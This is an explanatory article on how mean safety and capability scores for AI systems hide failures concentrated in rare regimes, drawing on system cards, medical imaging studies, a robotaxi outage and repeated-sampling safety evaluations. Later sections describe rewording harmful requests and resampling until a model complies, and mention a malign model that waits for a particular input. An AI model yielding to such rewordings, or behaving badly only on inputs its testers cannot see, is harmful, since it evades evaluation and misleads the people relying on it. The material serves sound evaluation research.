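# How average safety metrics hide error concentrated in rare regime changes

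## Averages, regimes and where error sits

Developers and researchers usually measure how safe or capable an AI system is by scoring it on many test cases and reporting the mean. That works well enough when the system performs about equally on all of them, but many systems don't. When most of the failures come from a small group of cases, such as one language or one unfamiliar kind of request, the mean mostly reflects performance on the large group, and it can improve while the small group gets worse. People also tend to grade forecasts about AI with one pooled score, which has the same weakness. The problem is worst when conditions have changed abruptly, because the earlier record is then a poor guide to the cases that matter.

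Three averages are common in claims about AI systems. The *mean refusal rate* is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model declines, averaged over the whole test set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, reports a similar average. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted a response as harmless if it didn't help with the harm requested. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of that gap comes from one policy area, illegal substances.

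An *average benchmark gain* is the difference between two models' mean scores on a set of standard tests. In June, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 60 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, a gain of four points. The current version of the index covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under that weighting, a four-point gain could mean four more points in every category, or 24 more in coding, eight fewer in science and no change elsewhere. A single model's category scores can also differ widely from its overall score. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

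*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. *Pooled calibration* checks this over all questions together. Suppose a model meets two equally common kinds of question, always answers with 70% confidence, and gets 90% of the first kind right and 50% of the second. It is right 70% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence is 20 points too low on the first kind and 20 points too high on the second. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for errors that cancel in this way in twelve language models on four benchmarks. They found that calibration often varied with the type of input, though some pairs of model and benchmark had a mostly uniform bias.

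### Regimes, regime changes and error share

A *regime* is a set of conditions under which cases arise in the same way, so that past error rates predict future ones. These conditions include the kind of input and the setting in which people use the system. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 illustrate both. The model responded safely to 99.30% of single requests touching on suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations on the same subject, where another model played the user with a scripted persona and tactics, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 points). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one bad turn makes a whole conversation count as a failure. Even so, anyone who had seen only the single-request figure would have badly misjudged how the model performed in longer conversations.

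Those results are for the model without the standing instructions that Anthropic's own chat site adds. With those instructions, the rate in long conversations rose to 94%, and Fable 5.1 moved ahead of Opus 5 on the overall test of harmful requests, with 99.53% against 98.54%.

A *regime change* is a shift to conditions under which past error rates no longer hold. A new kind of input, a new model release, or a break in a trend that forecasters had been extrapolating can cause one. Whether a shift counts as a regime change depends on what someone has already measured, so the first long conversation is one for a tester who has tried only single requests.

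Error concentrated in a rare regime change is easily confused with a rare failure inside a stable regime. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million, and that this rate never changes. A developer who tests it on 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, yet ten million requests after release will produce about ten. The test and real use differ only in the number of requests, so a larger test would have found the problem, as would a better method for estimating small probabilities.

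The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods of the latter kind. The Center, which researches the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, even when that probability is too small for anyone to find an example. The paper also warns that if the inputs in real use come from a different distribution, the estimate "might be highly uninformative" about what the model will do in practice. It gives the example of a malign model that knows it will one day receive a particular input, one that the testers don't know about or can't construct. This is a regime change, so the testers need information about the new conditions, and more samples from their own distribution won't help.

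The line between the two is not always clear. If a difficult kind of request always makes up 1% of traffic, the overall failure rate will be steady, and a developer could reasonably treat all traffic as one regime when predicting next month's total. The prediction no longer holds if the developer applies it to the difficult requests alone, or if their share of traffic changes.

*Error share* is the fraction of total error that comes from one regime or group of cases. *HealMed* (2026) evaluated language models on medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to answer 0.44% of the open-ended questions, which were asked in nine languages, or 16 of 3,600 (400 per language). Refusals count as errors here because the evaluation was looking for medical answers. Six refusals were in Swahili (1.50%) and eight in Zulu (2.00%), so two languages with 22% of the questions had an error share of about 88%.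 English and German had no refusals. Sixteen refusals are too few to support fine comparisons between languages, but they are clearly concentrated in Swahili and Zulu.

### The weighted sum

One piece of arithmetic connects these examples. Sort the cases into regimes so that each case belongs to exactly one. Then:

overall error = sum over regimes of (share of cases in the regime) × (error in the regime)

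The average error is E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ, where wᵢ is regime i's share of cases, eᵢ is the error within that regime, and the shares add up to 1. The error share of regime i is wᵢeᵢ / E. The identity is exact for any score that is a mean over cases, such as a failure rate or an accuracy.

A hypothetical assistant gets 99% of its requests from ordinary traffic and 1% from a rare regime. It fails on 0.1% of the ordinary requests and 30% of the rare ones. An update then halves the ordinary failure rate to 0.05% but raises the rare one to 34%. The failures per million requests are as follows.

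| | Share of cases | Failure rate before | Failures before | Failure rate after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 0.05% | 495 |
| Rare regime | 1% | 30% | 3,000 | 34% | 3,400 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.399% | 3,990 | 0.3895% | 3,895 |

Before the update, the overall failure rate is about 0.40%, or one in 250 requests. About 75% of those failures come from the rare regime, where nearly one in three requests fails. After the update, the overall rate falls to about 0.39%, but requests in the rare regime fail more often and account for about 87% of all failures. A developer who tracked only the average would count the update as modest progress.

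The rare regime could get even worse than this while the average still improved. Halving the ordinary failure rate prevents 495 failures per million requests. Only 10,000 of those requests fall in the rare regime, so its failure rate could rise to 34.95% before the average stopped improving. With these shares of traffic, lowering the ordinary failure rate by 0.01 percentage points offsets an increase of almost a full point in the rare regime.

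The overall rate can also move without any change in the model. Suppose the developer never ships the update, but the rare regime grows from 1% of traffic to 5%, perhaps because the product has reached new users. The overall failure rate roughly quadruples, from 0.40% to about 1.6%, even though the failure rate within each regime stays the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its sister configuration Mythos 5, published three months before the card for Fable 5.1, shows a milder version of the same pattern. On single harmful requests, Mythos 5 scored 97.09%, compared with 97.46% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged its handling of sensitive requests to be generally similar to that of earlier models, but also reported regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm. Unlike in the hypothetical case, the mean did not improve, but a reader who saw only the 0.37-point difference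 would have had no reason to suspect that subject in particular.

Run backwards, the identity gives the worst result that an average permits. If every failure came from one regime, the error in that regime would be E / w, up to a limit of 100%. An overall rate of 0.40% is thus compatible with a failure rate of about 40% in a regime with 1% of the cases, and with total failure in any regime below 0.4% of them. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, applied this bound to radiology software. One widely studied chest X-ray product averaged 84% sensitivity, meaning that it caught 84% of the patients who had the condition. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. For a group with 14% of the patients, 84% overall would permit a sensitivity of zero. (Strictly,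 the calculation needs each group's share of the patients who have the condition, which may differ from its share of everyone tested.)

These are the extremes consistent with the average. The true figures may well be close to 84% for everybody, but outsiders can seldom check. Of the 545 validation studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed, only 77 gave both the size of a demographic subgroup and the product's results for it.

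Averages can also mislead when positive and negative values cancel. This can happen with benchmark gains and calibration gaps, but not with failure rates, which are never negative, so good regimes can only dilute a bad one. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a pooled calibration error of 0.073 over 1,065 items, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The model was over-confident by 0.22 on one group of these items and under-confident by 0.05 on another, which held 681 of the items and so dominated the pooled figure.

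The same failure rates can give a reassuring mean under one set of shares and an alarming one under another, so the shares deserve some suspicion. They come from traffic in a live service, but a benchmark's designers choose them. A benchmark that gives science a quarter of the weight does not show that a quarter of anyone's requests are about science.

### Hidden stratification

In machine learning, much of the early concern about this came from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases which may affect a model's performance and patients. The paper points out that larger subsets can dominate the usual aggregate measures, so a good test result may give false reassurance about a small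 subset that nobody has labelled.

The researchers' most worrying case was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. An existing chest X-ray model had an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who reviewed the model's misses noticed that many lacked a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax images. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. So the model did worse on the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger and still needed a diagnosis.

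A second model, for hip fractures, caught 98.1% of them overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13% of all the fractures but, based on the published counts, roughly seven of the twelve or so that the model missed.

Rarity makes a regime's errors easy to overlook, but it does not by itself cause them. In a third dataset, of normal and abnormal bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a rare group fared better than a common one. Images showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases and had an AUC of 0.98, well above the overall 0.91. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% and had an AUC of 0.76. Hardware is easy to see, while joint disease is subtle and the original labels often left it out.

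Researchers have since raised the same concern outside medicine. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that single aggregate metrics hide language models' failures on rare knowledge, and that industry leaderboards rarely publish the breakdown. Burnell and colleagues have called for more detailed reporting across AI evaluation.

However, someone has to choose the groups before results can be broken down, and the obvious groups may be the wrong ones. Hospitals record age, sex and scanner type, so researchers split their results by those. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the records most readily available to developers. One reason, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), is that some of the drop in performance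 comes from properties of the image signal itself, which no clinical log contains. A model could therefore pass on every recorded subgroup and still fail in some regime.

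## Why an average can miss a concentrated failure

In the examples so far, the test data included the failures but the average diluted them, so a finer breakdown would have revealed them. No breakdown can reveal a failure if the test data leaves out the cases where it occurs. An average can also mislead when a few failures do far more damage than the rest, or when many copies of a system fail together.

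### Absence from the sample

Suppose a rare regime accounts for one request in 10,000, and a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests picked at random from ordinary use. Each request has a 0.9999 probability of falling outside the regime, so the probability that all 1,000 do is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In about nine out of ten such tests, the developer would measure the same failure rate whether the model handled the rare requests perfectly or failed on every one.

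Similar arithmetic shows how much a clean test can rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, at a time when some surgeons were claiming to have no deaths or complications.

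A thousand tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scales up measured failure rates in the same way. It presents the result as a first approximation because the calculation assumes independent events under fixed conditions.

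The bound limits the overall failure rate but barely constrains the rate inside the rare regime. If the model failed on every request there, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, or 1,000 failures in 10 million requests. The developer needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including even one request from the regime (the rule of three again). Bounding the failure rate inside the regime at 0.3% takes 1,000 tests from inside it with no failures, which would require about 10 million random tests. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the same problem with robots and drones, where standard testing can use up most of its budget on uneventful scenarios. Testers can reduce the number of tests needed by sampling more heavily where they expect failures and then correcting for the oversampling.

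Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, measured how slowly a test can turn up new kinds of failure. They took about 5,000 sessions of people using AI coding agents, had a language model identify the failures, and sorted them into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a kind of failure not yet seen. That chance started at about 15%. Their procedure needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that it had fallen below 10%. With broader categories, the chance would have fallen faster, because fewer failures would have counted as new.

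The value of a clean record also depends on how people will use the system. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. In these tests, evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each step and let it try a few times. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every later failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, evaluators can certify with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can certify this for only 10 attempts, because the agent then needs to succeed just once at each step rather than four times in a row.

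### Unequal severity

A failure rate gives a clumsy answer and a deleted database the same weight. Suppose that a system causes a loss of 1 in 1% of cases and a loss of 10,000 in one case in 100,000. The expected loss per case is

0.01 × 1 + 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11.

The large loss accounts for about one failure in a thousand but has an error share of 91%. A test of 1,000 cases misses it about 99% of the time, and the tester then reports an average loss of about 0.01, when the true average is 0.11. Nearly all the remaining tests contain exactly one large loss and give an average of about 10, roughly ninety times too high. The mean of the results over many tests would be close to 0.11, but hardly any single test gives a figure near that.

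The rule of three is not much help here. If a thousand cases contain no large loss, the rule puts the probability of one below 0.3%. If no loss can exceed 10,000, large losses then add at most 30 per case to the expected loss. That bound is 300 times the true figure of 0.10, and without a known maximum loss there is no bound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares this limit with any other based on sampling, because an event too unlikely for a test to detect could still cause unbounded harm.

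*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a safety constraint by the expected severity of the harm. It keeps the result out of the agent's overall reliability score, so high consistency scores can't offset a catastrophe. However, the product is still an average. A 10% chance of losing 1 and a 0.001% chance of losing 10,000 both give an expected loss of 0.1, but a test of 1,000 cases would almost certainly reveal the first and miss the second.

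Real losses come in more than two sizes. When the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows, the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, and a few of the largest losses can make up much of the total. Suppose every loss is at least 1 and exceeds any larger size x with probability 1/x. Losses between 1 and 10 contribute about 2.3 to the expected loss, as do losses between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If loss size has no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), many standard statistical results fail for such losses, and even CVaR, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases, can be infinite.

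A test can badly underestimate the mean loss even when losses have a ceiling. Readers commenting on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay about an imaginary fire insurer with infinite expected claims, pointed out that an insurer never owes more than the combined limits of its policies. Such a ceiling makes the mean finite. But if the losses in the example above are capped at one million, the true mean is about 15, while a typical test of 1,000 cases gives about 9.

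The essay's main argument also holds despite the objection. Its insurer prevents each kind of fire from recurring, which eliminates most fires, and most of the warnings, but not the largest fires. In the capped example, preventing every loss below 1,000 would remove 99.9% of the losses but slightly less than half of the expected cost.

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, capped by the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fitted a heavy-tailed model to the historical record and estimated that the true mean was almost three times the observed one when the data included smaller conflicts. Another version of the calculation gave factors between 1.6 and 7.5. The estimate depends heavily on the fitted model because the wars needed to check it haven't happened, so the finding that the observed mean is too low is more credible than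 the size of the gap.

### Shared causes

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a system, and each copy fails on 0.1% of days. The average is one failure a day, whether the copies fail independently or all at once.

| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of daily failures | 0.999 | 999 |
| Days with no failures | about 37% | 99.9% |
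| Chance of more than ten failures in a day | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If n copies each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p) when they fail independently and n²p(1 − p) when they always fail together. For the thousand copies here, the second variance is a thousand times the first. If every pair of copies has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the independent variance. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, makes the variance about eleven times as large.

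O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, so shared causes of failure also make the rule unreliable. If all the copies fail together on 0.1% of days, a 100-day trial has a 90% chance of showing no failures. The company could then count 100,000 failure-free copy-days and wrongly conclude that the failure rate is below 0.003%. The correct bound is 3%, because the trial contained only 100 independent observations, one for each day.

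Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that averages can also mislead for tasks with several steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of two steps 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it gets through both at the first try with probability 0.01%. If one hidden factor decides every attempt in a campaign, that probability is 1%, a hundred times higher. Testing each step in a fresh campaign would give the same 1% averages in both cases.

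Waymo's robotaxis are a documented case of many copies of a system having trouble at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. The cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, the answers slowed down, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

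Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo added that some of the stops came from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals.

On average, the cars handled the dark traffic signals well, crossing more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), however, counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of that time on hold. SFMTA could not fully separate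 the cars' effects from those of the power cut, but it also thought its staff had been too busy to record everything. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

The cars all depended on the same remote staff, rather than sharing a fault as in the thousand-copy example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 requests an hour, every car soon moves on, but at 900 the backlog grows by 300 an hour, even if each car asks for help at the same proportion of dark signals as before. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure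 in the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so one stuck car could trap the next.

The power cut was a regime change too. Waymo reported that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, but that record poorly predicted how the procedure would work in a large one.

Other fleets have stopped at once for different reasons. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis had halted in Wuhan, which police attributed to a "system failure" while still investigating. One advantage of shared faults is that a few incidents can expose a problem in every copy. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

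Different language models can also share failures, which matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a HELM benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, at least about double the baseline, and that more accurate models tended to agree more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters whose errors correlate this strongly removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent.

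The paper compares its correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also inevitable when forecasters answer the same questions, because an outcome that surprises everyone pushes all their errors in the same direction.

### When the mean is the right quantity

The mean can still be the right basis for a decision. Suppose that losses add up, so that two equal failures are twice as bad as one, and that future cases match the test in both the proportion of each regime and the average loss within it. The expected total loss over N cases is then N times the mean loss per case, however concentrated the failures are. Correlation between failures changes the spread of the total but not its expected value. Under these assumptions, anyone choosing between two systems for a large number of cases should prefer the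 one with the lower mean loss.

The hypothetical update described earlier cut failures from 3,990 to 3,895 per million requests while making the rare regime worse. If all failures do equal harm and the traffic doesn't change, a developer who held the update back to protect the rare regime would allow 95 more failures per million requests. There could still be good reasons to hold it back, for instance if failures in the rare regime did more harm. In that case the developer should compare mean losses instead of mean failure rates.

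An upper bound is a poor substitute for the mean when choosing between systems. Suppose an old system has a long record of failing on 0.2% of requests, and a new one has passed 1,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three gives the new system an upper bound of 0.3%, so a cautious developer comparing the two figures would keep the old one. But 0.3% is the highest rate that is plausible given the tests. The best estimate is about 0.1% if the developer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and about 0.05% under another common starting assumption. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire in such calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the risk.

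The mean also has to be finite, and the test has to be large enough to estimate it. In the example with the loss of 10,000, the right figure for a decision is 0.11, but a test of 1,000 cases will almost never produce an estimate close to it.

After a regime change, future cases may no longer resemble the tested ones, because the mix of regimes has shifted or an untested regime has appeared. Whether the total loss equals the sum of the individual losses is a separate condition. A regime change doesn't necessarily break it, and it can fail even in a stable regime. For example, a city can clear one stalled car on each of ten days more easily than ten on the same evening. Both conditions failed in San Francisco, because the outage was larger than any the procedure had handled and each waiting car added to a common backlog.

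Sometimes a developer can correct for a shift in advance. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use by giving more weight to results on tasks that the test under-represents. The developer must know how common each task is in real use relative to the test, and that ratio must be bounded. A developer who knows the failure rate in each regime can also predict the effect of a growing share of rare requests, as in the earlier example. Reweighting can't work if the test contained no rare requests, because there are no results for them.

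Li and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the failure rate can change arbitrarily between trials. Past trials then give no information about the next one, so no stopping rule can work. Their guarantee depends on a fixed mix of tasks in real use. Under that assumption, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers find more of them. That chance can rise again when people start using the system for something new.

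## Refusal rates and rare harmful outputs

To measure a mean refusal rate, a tester sends a model a list of harmful requests, usually collects one answer to each, has a judge decide which answers are harmful, and averages the results. The judge is normally a classifier or another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, with 313 requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. Its judge gives a refusal a score of zero. It scores any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing the answer is, so a rambling, unhelpful answer also scores close to zero.

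Collecting only one answer per request throws away a lot of information. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so a model can refuse a request 999 times and help with it on the thousandth try. The *per-query failure probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed request is a failure. If request i has failure probability pᵢ, a test with M requests estimates

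mean failure rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M.

Sampling one answer per request gives an unbiased estimate of this mean but little information about any individual pᵢ. For example, if the mean failure rate across 100 requests is 1%, the mean refusal rate is 99%, but the model could always help with one request and never with the other 99, or it could help with each of them 1% of the time. In the second case, someone who asks 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer to any request they choose.

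*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) measures how many failing requests a short test misses. The researchers sent 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark to two open models, collecting five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
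| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

The longer run doubled the number of prompts known to fail on Qwen and more than tripled it on Gemma, a benefit that a tester who looked only at the mean would have missed. All of Gemma's unsafe answers came from 5% of the prompts, and the failure rate on those prompts averaged about 12%.

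The failures that the short run missed were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple model on the five-answer results and used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five tries. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% expected by chance. All these counts include some mistakes by the judge. One of the researchers also graded 200 of the answers and agreed with about 81% of the judge's "unsafe" labels.

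### Ten thousand answers to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took repeated sampling much further. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and collected 10,000 sampled answers to each request. For comparison, they also collected one *greedy* answer to each request, for which the model always picks the most likely next token. A version of the StrongREJECT judge scored every answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

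| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look very safe when judged by their greedy answers. But after 10,000 samples, Llama-3.1-8B had given at least one harmful answer to about three quarters of the requests, and even Olmo-3-7B had to more than a sixth.

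These percentages count requests that produced at least one harmful answer, so a request that fails once in 10,000 answers counts as much as one that fails every time. The percentage can only rise as the tester collects more answers, and it would eventually approach 100% for any model whose failure probabilities aren't exactly zero, so it means little without the number of samples. The two columns also differ in how the model's words were selected. If a model's most likely answer to a request is a refusal, the greedy test records a refusal, even if a good share of the sampled answers are harmful.

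Rare harmful outputs matter more when there are many requests. Someone who asks once will usually get a refusal, but a determined person can keep asking, and a service with enough traffic will produce even very rare failures. But Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a single harmful answer to one of them does limited damage.

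The number of answers sampled per request also changed how the models ranked on safety. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 answers it did so for more requests. A developer choosing between these two models could therefore pick either, depending on how many answers the test sampled. The other three models kept their places, with Llama-3.2-1B the worst and Olmo-3-7B the best in both columns.

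Small changes in wording also shifted the estimated failure probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword each of the 313 requests in 25 ways, without telling it to make them more effective. It refused to reword four of them. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.

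That comparison uses the highest of 25 noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. However, direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. Some rewordings softened the request. One original asked for cleaning products to poison a neighbour's dog with, and its rewording asked for products that "might poison" the dog, which someone trying to protect the animal could also ask. So part of the shift probably comes from differences in meaning. Even so, a failure probability measured on one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

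### How much of this is judge error?

For each model, the judge had to grade more than three million answers, which gave it a lot of opportunities to be wrong. Imagine a model that never gives a harmful answer, and a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The probability that the judge flags at least one of 10,000 answers to a given request is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This very accurate judge would wrongly report harmful answers to about 198 of the 313 requests, which is almost exactly the result for Qwen2.5-7B. Wrongly flagging only about 1.3 answers in 10,000 would produce the whole 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

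Angell and colleagues list the judge among the paper's limitations. They call such judges fallible and a potential source of error, and add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful behaviour that the judge misses. But they don't give a false-positive rate, which readers need to interpret the table.

The results give some indirect evidence about the judge's false-positive rate. If this rate is the same on every request, it can't be much above 2 in 100,000 on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because at a higher rate the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests even if Olmo had never failed. If the same limit applies to Llama-3.1-8B, false alarms explain at most 18 of its 74 percentage points, and the model gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

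But both assumptions can fail. False alarms can cluster on particular requests, and one model's answers may be harder to grade than another's. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 992 of the answers harmless. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark wrongly flagged six of these, or 0.6%, and OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 45, or 4.5%. These rates are 60 and 450 times the one in 10,000 assumed above.

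These rates don't carry over directly to the StrongREJECT judge, which was not among the eight, because answers to attack prompts are harder to grade than plain refusals, but the pattern of mistakes is still informative. Of the 34 Llama-3 answers that OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI's tool and HarmBench's classifier also disagreed about which model was safer. HarmBench's classifier found more successful attacks on Llama-2 (4.4% against 1.9%), and OpenAI's tool found more on Llama-3 (7.7% against 3.5%), while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

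If all of a judge's false alarms fall on a tenth of the requests, an average rate of one in 10,000 means a rate of one in 1,000 within that tenth. After 10,000 samples per request, the judge would flag nearly all of those requests and none of the others. That is about 10% of the total, compared with 63% if the false alarms were spread evenly. Such clustering also weakens the ceiling derived from Olmo's result, since the judge could be making very frequent mistakes on a few requests.

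The judge's original validation used too few answers to show that the judge's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000. Souly and colleagues compared it with human labels on 1,361 answers, which is plenty for checking average scores. But even if that sample contained no false positives, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 harmless answers with no false positives.

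*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. People labeled 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged at effectively the same cutoff, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Most of these answers came from attacks, one of which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps what a judge flags, so it tends to collect the judge's mistakes. The judge may well be more accurate on answers to plain requests, but searching through 10,000 of those for one that it flags also tends to pick out its mistakes.

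The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request before concluding that a model has failed. If 22% of flagged answers were harmful and the judge's mistakes were independent, five flagged answers would give about a 70% chance that at least one was harmful, and twelve would give about 95%. A judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request will probably wrongly flag similar ones, so more flagged answers are needed to reach those percentages.

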